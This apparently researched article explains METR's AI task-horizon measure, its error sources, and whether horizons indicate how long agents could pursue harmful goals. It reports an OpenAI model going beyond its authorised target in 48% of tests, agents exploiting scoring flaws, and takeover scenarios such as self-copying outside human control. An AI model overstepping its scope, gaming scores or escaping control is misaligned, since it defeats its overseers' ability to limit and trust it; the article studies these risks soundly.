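# What benchmark scores and messy real-world work show about the coherence of AI agents

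## Task horizons, coherence and the step from one to the other

An AI agent is a computer program that works toward a goal through a series of actions. It runs a command or fills in a web page, checks the result, and picks the next step. It is built on a language model, the same kind of system that answers questions in a chat window. Engineers build a scaffold around the model, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and feeds each result back to it until the job ends or the budget runs out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives everyday examples such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and installing software.

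Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how large a job an AI agent can finish alone, because each test soon becomes too easy and scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR, a research nonprofit, proposed measuring tasks by human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it.

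Task horizons have grown from seconds to days. People concerned with AI safety watch them because an AI system that had acquired a harmful goal of its own would presumably have to pursue it for a long time to do serious damage, and longer horizons seem to indicate that agents could. But the same agents that finish week-long programming tasks do worse when the work is vague, depends on background knowledge, or calls for judgment. The horizon may therefore overstate how long they could pursue a harmful project. It may also understate it, depending on what the horizon measures.

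### How METR computes a task horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, which in 2025 numbered 170 and came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second; one is to pick which of four file names is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by rewriting part of it for graphics chips. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

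METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable human times, it estimates the length.

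These professionals know their field but have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's internal programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and perhaps much less for an insider.

Then the agent attempts every task several times, since the same agent can pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent earned its score by exploiting a scoring flaw.

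The last step turns all this into one number. Plot each task's success rate against its human time, with time on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling takes up the same width. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the fall:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls around h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, generalize this to a success curve drawn by whatever method predicts best. The horizon for any probability is then the task length at which the curve reaches that probability.

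### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is now an old model but a convenient example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to recover the curve, on which the odds of success are (h / t)^β. The 50% figure gives h = 137 minutes. At 25 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, so (137 / 25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81.

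Now take a task that would occupy a person for a full eight-hour day, 480 minutes. The odds are (137 / 480)^0.81, or about 0.36 to 1, which is a 26% chance. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.76, so success fades gradually:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
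| 40 hours | 9% |

(The last row stretches the curve past the longest task in the 2025 suite, which took 30 hours, and deserves less trust than the others.)

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. An agent with a horizon of about two hours still finishes some day-long tasks, and it fails at a fair number of tasks that would take a person less than two hours.

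### Where the figures stand now

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from then until early 2025. Using the enlarged suite, METR found faster growth among models since 2023, with the horizon doubling every 131 days, and raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026 with its latest evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

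The two figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. Going from 214 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about three and a half doublings, and GPT-5 and Astra are thirteen months apart, so each doubling took a little under four months. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the older trend to a horizon of one work month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, agents would reach that horizon in the spring of 2027. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

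### What the horizon does not measure

The week in a week-long horizon is the time a human would need for a task, and it measures the task's difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standing page of results, answers "No" to the question of whether such a horizon means that an agent can work unattended for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up. An agent might therefore finish a human's week of work in an afternoon. Running for a month without achieving anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

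Confusion over this is common enough that METR's own staff complain about it. Derek Thompson, who collected the main misunderstandings of the chart, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx telling MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph."

The distinction matters a good deal when someone treats an agent's task horizon as evidence about its persistence, though it is minor if the only question is how much programming the agent can do.

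### Coherence, capability and reliability

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions keep serving the same goal over a long period. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries, whether or not it keeps to one goal for long. Reliability is how often it succeeds in repeated attempts at the same kind of task.

People can be capable, coherent and reliable in any combination. A builder who does beautiful work but keeps abandoning half-finished kitchens for new ones is capable but has little coherence. An amateur who spends ten years on a perpetual-motion machine is coherent but will never succeed. A builder who finishes every kitchen but gets the plumbing wrong in one out of five is capable and coherent, but not reliable enough to hire without an inspector.

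The horizon doesn't separate these, because it depends only on whether the finished work passed. Comparing horizons at different success rates partly separates reliability from the rest. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so an agent that sometimes completed a difficult task could not be relied on to complete a moderate one. But much of what looks like unreliability comes from differences between tasks of the same length, only some of which the agent can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on each task.

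Coherence is harder to isolate. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an early review in a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Astra stays coherent over billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a single agent thread. This claim does address the right property, how long an agent stays on course, but it is a launch-day impression from people who had been using the model on their own engineering work, so it is hard to compare with a horizon of 40 hours.

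### Clean and messy tasks

METR builds its tasks to be fair to people and agents alike, so nearly all of them are clean. A clean task is self-contained, comes with full instructions, and has a success criterion that a program can check. An example would be converting a list of 500 dates from the American format to the European one. The list contains everything needed, and a program can compare the result with an answer key.

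A messy task has features common in real work but rare in benchmarks, such as unclear success, scarce resources, irreversible mistakes or other people to deal with. Moving a firm to a new office is messy because nobody can say exactly what a good move would be, money is limited, the landlord and the staff want different things, and a signed lease is binding. Messiness comes in degrees, and Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features.

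Length and messiness are separate properties, though long projects in ordinary life tend to be messy. Converting five million irregular dates by hand would take a long time but would not be messy, whereas a two-minute phone call to a furious customer is messy.

### From horizons to harmful goals

Misaligned pursuit means sustained action by an AI system toward a goal that its developers and users did not intend. The thought that horizons tell us how close AI systems are to dangerous misaligned pursuit is widespread but seldom spelled out. It needs three premises:

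1. Misaligned pursuit becomes dangerous only when a system can act coherently for a long time.
2. Task horizons measure that kind of coherence.
3. Horizons measured on clean tasks carry over to the messy world.

If all three premises hold, a short horizon is reassuring and a fast-growing one is alarming. If horizons measured on clean tasks don't carry over to messy work, the chart overstates the danger. If short bursts of action are enough to cause serious harm, the danger could arrive well before the horizon looks worrying. An error in the second premise could make the chart overstate or understate the danger.

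The case for the first premise rests on the kinds of catastrophe people have in mind. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of an AI system that autonomously develops weapons of mass destruction and one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. Both are long projects with many steps. The premise's weak point is the word "only". OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards (Astra never did). An overstep like that takes one bad decision during assigned work. It probably serves the assigned task rather than a goal of the model's own, so it isn't misaligned pursuit in the full sense, but it suggests that an agent can do something its users would have forbidden without staying coherent for weeks.

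METR's idea of a task gives the second premise some support, because its tasks are meant to be units that nobody can trivially split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous repairs. An agent can hardly succeed at that without holding to one purpose from start to finish.

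But a task that takes people a long time may not take the agent many steps. If an agent writes in one go what takes a programmer a day of trial and error, its success is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of persistence. Failures are ambiguous too. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and sorted them by cause. In 16 the agent had abandoned the task too early, which looks like a lapse of coherence. In seven it had made an error of reasoning or mental arithmetic, and may still have been holding to its goal. Both kinds of failure lower the horizon by the same amount. The instructions for a METR task also state the goal at the outset, whereas a system with a goal of its own would have to hold on to it through work that other people had assigned for other purposes.

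Most of the public argument has been about the third premise. In its favour, Kwa and colleagues found that although agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different absolute levels. On this evidence, agents in messy settings may be well below the current headline figure but still be approaching the level it had reached some time earlier.

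Forecasters rely on the chart most openly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August, and that he lowered his expectations when it didn't come. Cotra (2026) revised in the other direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a work week. Neither forecast requires the first two premises, since both concern what AI systems will be able to do rather than what they will persist in doing.

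The inference from the chart to danger is more visible in politics and safety research. Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Senator Bernie Sanders and others. Jacob Steinhardt, writing about AI safety, has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that alerted governments to climate change.

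METR itself is more careful about inferring from tasks to projects. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, but METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The evaluators had seen it occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5.2, judging it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but probably still unable to fully automate AI research.

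The doubters mostly attack the third premise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR put the wrong result in its headline. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and since those tasks most resemble real work, that figure arguably deserved the attention the rising line received. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations more than thirty times too long at 80% success. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports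 a similar result from METR's new judgment tasks, where AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff and the staff found none of them useful.

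## How far off the horizon figure can be on clean tasks

Horizon estimates can be far off even on the clean tasks METR uses. Some errors make the estimates too high and others make them too low. These errors matter much more for the horizon of any single model than for the long-run rate of growth.

### Newcomers and maintainers

A horizon is measured in hours of a newcomer's time, and on some of METR's own programming jobs newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a horizon of 16 hours corresponds to between 53 minutes and 3 hours 12 minutes of a maintainer's time, and the work week that the best models now reach corresponds to roughly two to eight hours.

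METR also thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because professionals have far more context than its testers do. The size of the error is less certain. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them than on a real codebase. Some of the time spent learning a project is also needed only once. If a newcomer spends ten hours reading the code and then works as fast as the maintainer, a 16-hour job would take the maintainer six hours, but a 40-hour job would take 30, so dividing by 18 is probably too much for long tasks.

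The relevant horizon for a harmful goal depends on the setting. An agent breaking into an unfamiliar network faces staff who know the network well, so its horizon in maintainer hours is more relevant. An agent that has worked for months in its developer's codebase and has notes to draw on might have an insider's advantage that METR's tasks don't test.

### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite at the time took people eight hours or more, and none took longer than about 30 hours.

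METR can locate an agent's horizon only if it has some tasks that the agent mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show where its success runs out. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task.

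METR gets these intervals by resampling. It draws a new suite at random from the existing tasks, allowing repeats, and refits the curve, many times over. When a draw happens to include mostly long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved, the curve hardly falls within the range of the data and reaches 50% far beyond it. Other draws include mostly failures and give a horizon of a few hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

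Running the agent more often on the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the horizon estimate much. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI either passed all its runs at a task or failed them all, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

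A shortage of tasks can also lower a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, passed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The forum user shash42 (2025) explains in *How to game the METR plot* that the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. There were only six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

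Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee suspects that many programmers would have to quit their day jobs to make one. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 has much longer tasks, so METR can now report horizons of about a work week. But according to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates. That was already true of the long tasks in the previous suite, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The longest horizons therefore still depend on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

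### The shape of the curve

METR's method assumes that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much the results depend on that choice. METR had just found that its fitting mistakenly penalized steep curves. Correcting this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 12 hours.

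The logistic curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which agents occasionally fail. A few such failures are so unlikely under a steep curve that the fitting procedure produces a shallower one, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Across the reasonable alternatives that METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Nearly all of these figures stayed inside the published intervals, which are wide.

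According to shash42, the exponential trend is almost entirely a product of the logistic curve. But a METR employee replied under the post with a cruder curve that also gave an exponential trend. The employee thinks the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly across doublings of length, while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. A small rise in score can therefore mean a large rise in the horizon. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long.

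Nguyen and Fithian tested whether a doubling at one point on the chart is as big an achievement as a doubling at another. They applied two statistical tools to results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks.

Item-response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each task a hidden difficulty and each AI a hidden ability, and works both out from the pattern of passes and failures. A task that only the strongest AIs pass must be hard, and an AI that passes hard tasks must be able. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, the chance of success is

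p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − βθ))

where α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Human time helps to predict θ, but a particular task can be harder or easier for AIs than its length suggests.

The other tool is a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces joined end to end. Nguyen and Fithian use one to convert human time into average difficulty. METR's method in effect uses a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The spline can bend but can't slope downward.

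The curve of AI difficulty against human completion time turned out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is on average hardly harder than one that takes two minutes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of task length outside the flat stretch and by a tenth of a unit inside it. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 would then take about 0.3 units of extra ability, and moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take about 3.3. The two moves look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

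The finding matters most for the history of the trend. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1's was about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so most of that tenfold rise lay in the flat stretch and took less new ability than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's methods predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those AIs' new horizons fell outside METR's intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest AIs.

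Nguyen and Fithian also found that their rescaled ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

Beyond 30 hours, they see no reason to expect the line to stay straight. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AIs, a small improvement could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply, the horizon could stall even as agents kept improving. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fits four reasonable growth models to METR's results and finds that they describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

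*BRIDGE* (2026) also fits a straight line between task difficulty and human time, using METR's data, and then estimates human times for other benchmarks that lack them. If a task's difficulty falls in the flat stretch, its human time could be anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its staff's estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors don't fully cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length somebody overestimated. An agent that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

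To estimate how much error in the human times affects the horizons, METR added more random error to those times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure. It thinks noise might be inflating the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by around 30%, but it can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

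Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, lowers the horizon figure. When a tester works for ten hours and doesn't finish, the task presumably takes longer than ten hours, but METR averages only the successful times. Thomas Kwa, one of the main people behind the original study, defends the choice in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, arguing that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%.

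A more radical correction compares agents with the testers directly, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI succeeds more often than METR's testers did. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But if many testers gave up for reasons unrelated to their ability, as Kwa reports, better-motivated people would be harder to beat, and this measure overstates how well AIs compare with people.

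ErnestScribbler's largest figure, the factor of 2.3 in either direction, assumes a systematic error in which METR's testers as a group were too fast or too slow by about as much as one tester typically differs from another. This error would hardly change doubling times, because multiplying every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and doesn't change the growth rate.

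An error that changes with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even this kind of error would barely affect the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and a twofold error at the far end would add or remove only one.

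The answer works less well for the past year. The three and a half doublings between GPT-5's horizon and a work week took thirteen months. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are off by a factor of two, the real number of doublings is two and a half or four and a half, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.2 months. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had raised the same worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because METR hadn't timed anyone on most of the longer tasks.

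### Training on tasks like the benchmark

AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Kwa thinks this is a problem for any automatically graded benchmark, because whatever a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies train on, which Kwa calls "hard."

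This can happen without anyone cheating. As shash42 points out, METR has published a description of each task in HCAST, which supplies most of the suite, and most of the HCAST tasks that take between an hour and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs. AI companies want their models to be good at these anyway. METR has found similar trends in other fields, but a critic in Transformer argues that the companies fine-tune for those benchmarks too, so they can't serve as independent confirmation.

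METR's partial reply is that about 85% of its tasks are private, and that dropping the public ones changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of public machine learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had never passed and Opus 4.6 passed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so the skill seems real.

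This deals with leaked answers better than it deals with Kwa's argument, since a private task can still closely resemble thousands of training tasks. A stronger reply is that practice produces real ability. An agent that has learned to break into computers by solving contest problems can break into computers, and its horizon on such problems is real. But it would be a mistake to assume the same horizon for work that nobody can grade automatically. Parts of a harmful project could be graded automatically, for example by checking whether a stolen password works, and for those parts training on similar tasks is no reason to discount the horizon.

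The errors overlap, so multiplying the corrections together would overstate their combined effect. For Opus 4.6, dropping the public tasks cuts the horizon by 40%, and adjusting for noise cuts it by 36%. Multiplying these corrections would give a 62% cut, but doing both actually cuts the horizon by 56%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
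| Newcomers' times as the yardstick | Too long, if read as maintainers' hours | 5 to 18 times on METR's own jobs, probably less on long tasks |
| Few long tasks | Either way | 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Logistic curve | Too long for recent models | Alternatives are up to 35% lower |
| Flat difficulty from 2 to 30 minutes | Exaggerates progress across that range | Large for GPT-4-era models, small for the strongest |
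| Random error in human times | Too long for the best models | Correction of perhaps 30%, possibly 0–60% |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Too short | Counting them adds 28–47% |
| Systematic error in human times | Either way | A factor of 2.3 |
| Training on similar tasks | Too long, if applied to work that a program can't grade | Unknown |

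## Messy tasks and incomplete instructions

Even a perfect measurement of agents' time horizon on clean tasks would not show how well they do on messy ones. The 16 messiness factors that Kwa and colleagues used give a first measure of the difference, but even the messiest tasks in their suite were less messy than ordinary professional work.

### The 16 factors

Each factor is a yes-or-no question about the task, and the messiness score is the number of yeses. Two contractors and a METR researcher did the rating. The factors fall into nine loose groups:

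| Group | What earns a point |
|---|---|
| Feedback | The agent has no ready way to check its answer. It is hard to tell whether an effect came from the agent's own actions. |
| Resources | Success depends on spending something irreplaceable wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses. |
| Reversibility | The agent can't easily get back to the starting point. A weaker professional would have a better than 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work. |
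| Changing surroundings | The situation changes in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing. |
| Other agents | Opponents exploit weak play. The task needs real-time coordination. |
| Unclear goals | Part of the scoring is hidden, which makes the best course uncertain. Work can meet the letter of the instructions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this. A program can't do all the scoring. |
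| Novelty | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty. The agent must gather information it couldn't have known beforehand. |
| Self-modification | The agent must alter itself or build itself a tool. It must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks. |
| Origin | The task is a whole real-world job, or represents one, and nobody has simplified it. |

Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes slows down for reasons unrelated to the agent's changes. After each slowdown, the agent can't tell whether its last change was to blame. Or suppose an agent is asked for a good small language model with a certain accuracy. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment could meet the stated accuracy requirement but would be too slow to use.

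Every yes counts for one point, regardless of how much it matters. For example, coming from somebody's real job earns a task the same one point as having an opponent who punishes every weak move.

### Two tasks scored by hand

METR's 56-minute data-conversion task gets one point for messiness because it resembles a job that programmers really do, and another because the agent has to work out from examples conversion rules it couldn't have known beforehand. It gets no other points, for a total of 2 out of 16, because the agent can check its program against the examples and undo any mistake, nothing changes while it works, and a program does the scoring. A stricter rater might call the task a simplified exercise and give it 1, and a more generous one might give it 3 because a program that had only memorised the examples would be useless.

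For comparison, a job from METR's own codebase scores 6 points. Apart from a short title, the entire instruction was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Hierarchical bootstrapping is the resampling method behind METR's confidence intervals.) The job gets one point for being real work and another because the maintainers graded the results by reading them. It gets a third because the fix has to suit the rest of the code as well as run, and a fourth because the agent is told the fault but has to work out what would count as a fix. The last two points are for the lack of a test and the need to find out how the existing code weights things before changing anything. Nothing about the job is scarce, irreversible or contested.

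A maintainer fixed the fault in 20 minutes. A contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, the mark for work that needs changes before anyone can use it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each tried five times and scored zero every time. This result is suggestive, but a single job is weak evidence. With its horizon of 39 minutes, o1 would have had about a 28% chance of success on a typical 113-minute benchmark task, and an agent with that chance would fail all five attempts nearly 20% of the time.

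### What the regression found

To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate for each task, which is the agents' actual success rate minus the rate that the task's length predicts. If agents pass 30% of their runs on a task whose length predicts 50%, the excess is minus 20 percentage points. They then fitted a straight line to the excess rates and messiness scores of the HCAST tasks.

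Each extra point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in success rate, relative to the prediction from task length alone (slope −0.081). At that rate, the success rate would be about 32 percentage points lower on a task with a messiness score of six than on an equally long task with a score of two. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

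This probably overstates how much messiness itself hurts agents. The raters chose factors they thought would be hard for the models of the time, and Kwa and colleagues say this biases the score somewhat against those models. They also expect the adjustment to work less well for models released much later.

Making a task messier can even help an AI agent. Kwa and colleagues took one task, finding a fact in a folder of research papers, then replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped naming the report that held the answer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the real name was "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

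### Will the gap close on schedule?

Between January 2023 and May 2025, Kwa and colleagues found, agents improved by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner half of tasks that take people less than an hour. These similar gains might suggest that agents lag on messy work by a fixed amount, and that progress on messy work will follow progress on clean work after a fixed delay.

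Each extra point of messiness lowers an agent's success rate by 8 percentage points, which, near an even chance of success, is about the same as making the task 45% longer. The average rated task scored 3.2, and Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15. By a rough calculation, if every point kept having the same effect, horizons on tasks as messy as paper-writing would be about 9 to 80 times shorter than on the rated tasks. Closing that gap would take three to six doublings, a delay of roughly two to four years at the old seven-month pace or one to two years at the recent pace of 3.6 months.

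The weak point is the assumption that each additional point of messiness lowers performance by the same amount. No rated task scored above 8, so the range for a research paper lies beyond the data, and even the "messier half" of tasks was only mildly messy. Messy features may also compound, because an irreversible mistake is much more dangerous when the agent gets no feedback and may not find out that it is about to make one.

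The parallel trends in percentage points are also compatible with a growing gap in time horizon between messier and cleaner tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success rises from 30% to 70% on the messier half and from 55% to 95% on the cleaner half. Both gain 40 points, but on METR's usual curve, the horizon would have doubled about 2.8 times on the messier tasks and 4.6 times on the cleaner ones.

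Agents would reach long horizons on messy work much later if they are improving at it more slowly than if they are only behind by a fixed factor. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which horizons start at o1's 39 minutes, double every 218 days, and reach one month after 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, whereas making each doubling take twice as long delays it by another 4.8 years. In today's terms, if horizons double every 3.6 months on clean tasks and every seven months on messy ones, the ratio between them doubles about every seven months.

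In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work but leaves open whether the difference is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa stands by the long-run trend on software and research tasks, but lists messy and poorly defined work among the things the task suite doesn't represent well. He adds that there is too little data for some analyses of subsets, and comparing the messier and cleaner halves of the suite is an analysis of that kind.

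Later work hasn't settled the question. In March, a researcher at METR (2026) ranked the choice of tasks, including how messy they are, as the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), an August survey of research on long-running agents, calls the carry-over to messier tasks "contested rather than settled". The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks in November suggest that a gap remained after eighteen months of very fast progress on clean tasks, but they don't show whether it had narrowed.

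### Horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR studied a similar question across different kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks that had published scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks, then solved for the time horizon that would produce that score. The method is crude, and METR warns that any single result is noisy.

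In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the agent looks at a screen and works the mouse and keyboard, though they grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other three areas. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling around every 20 months.

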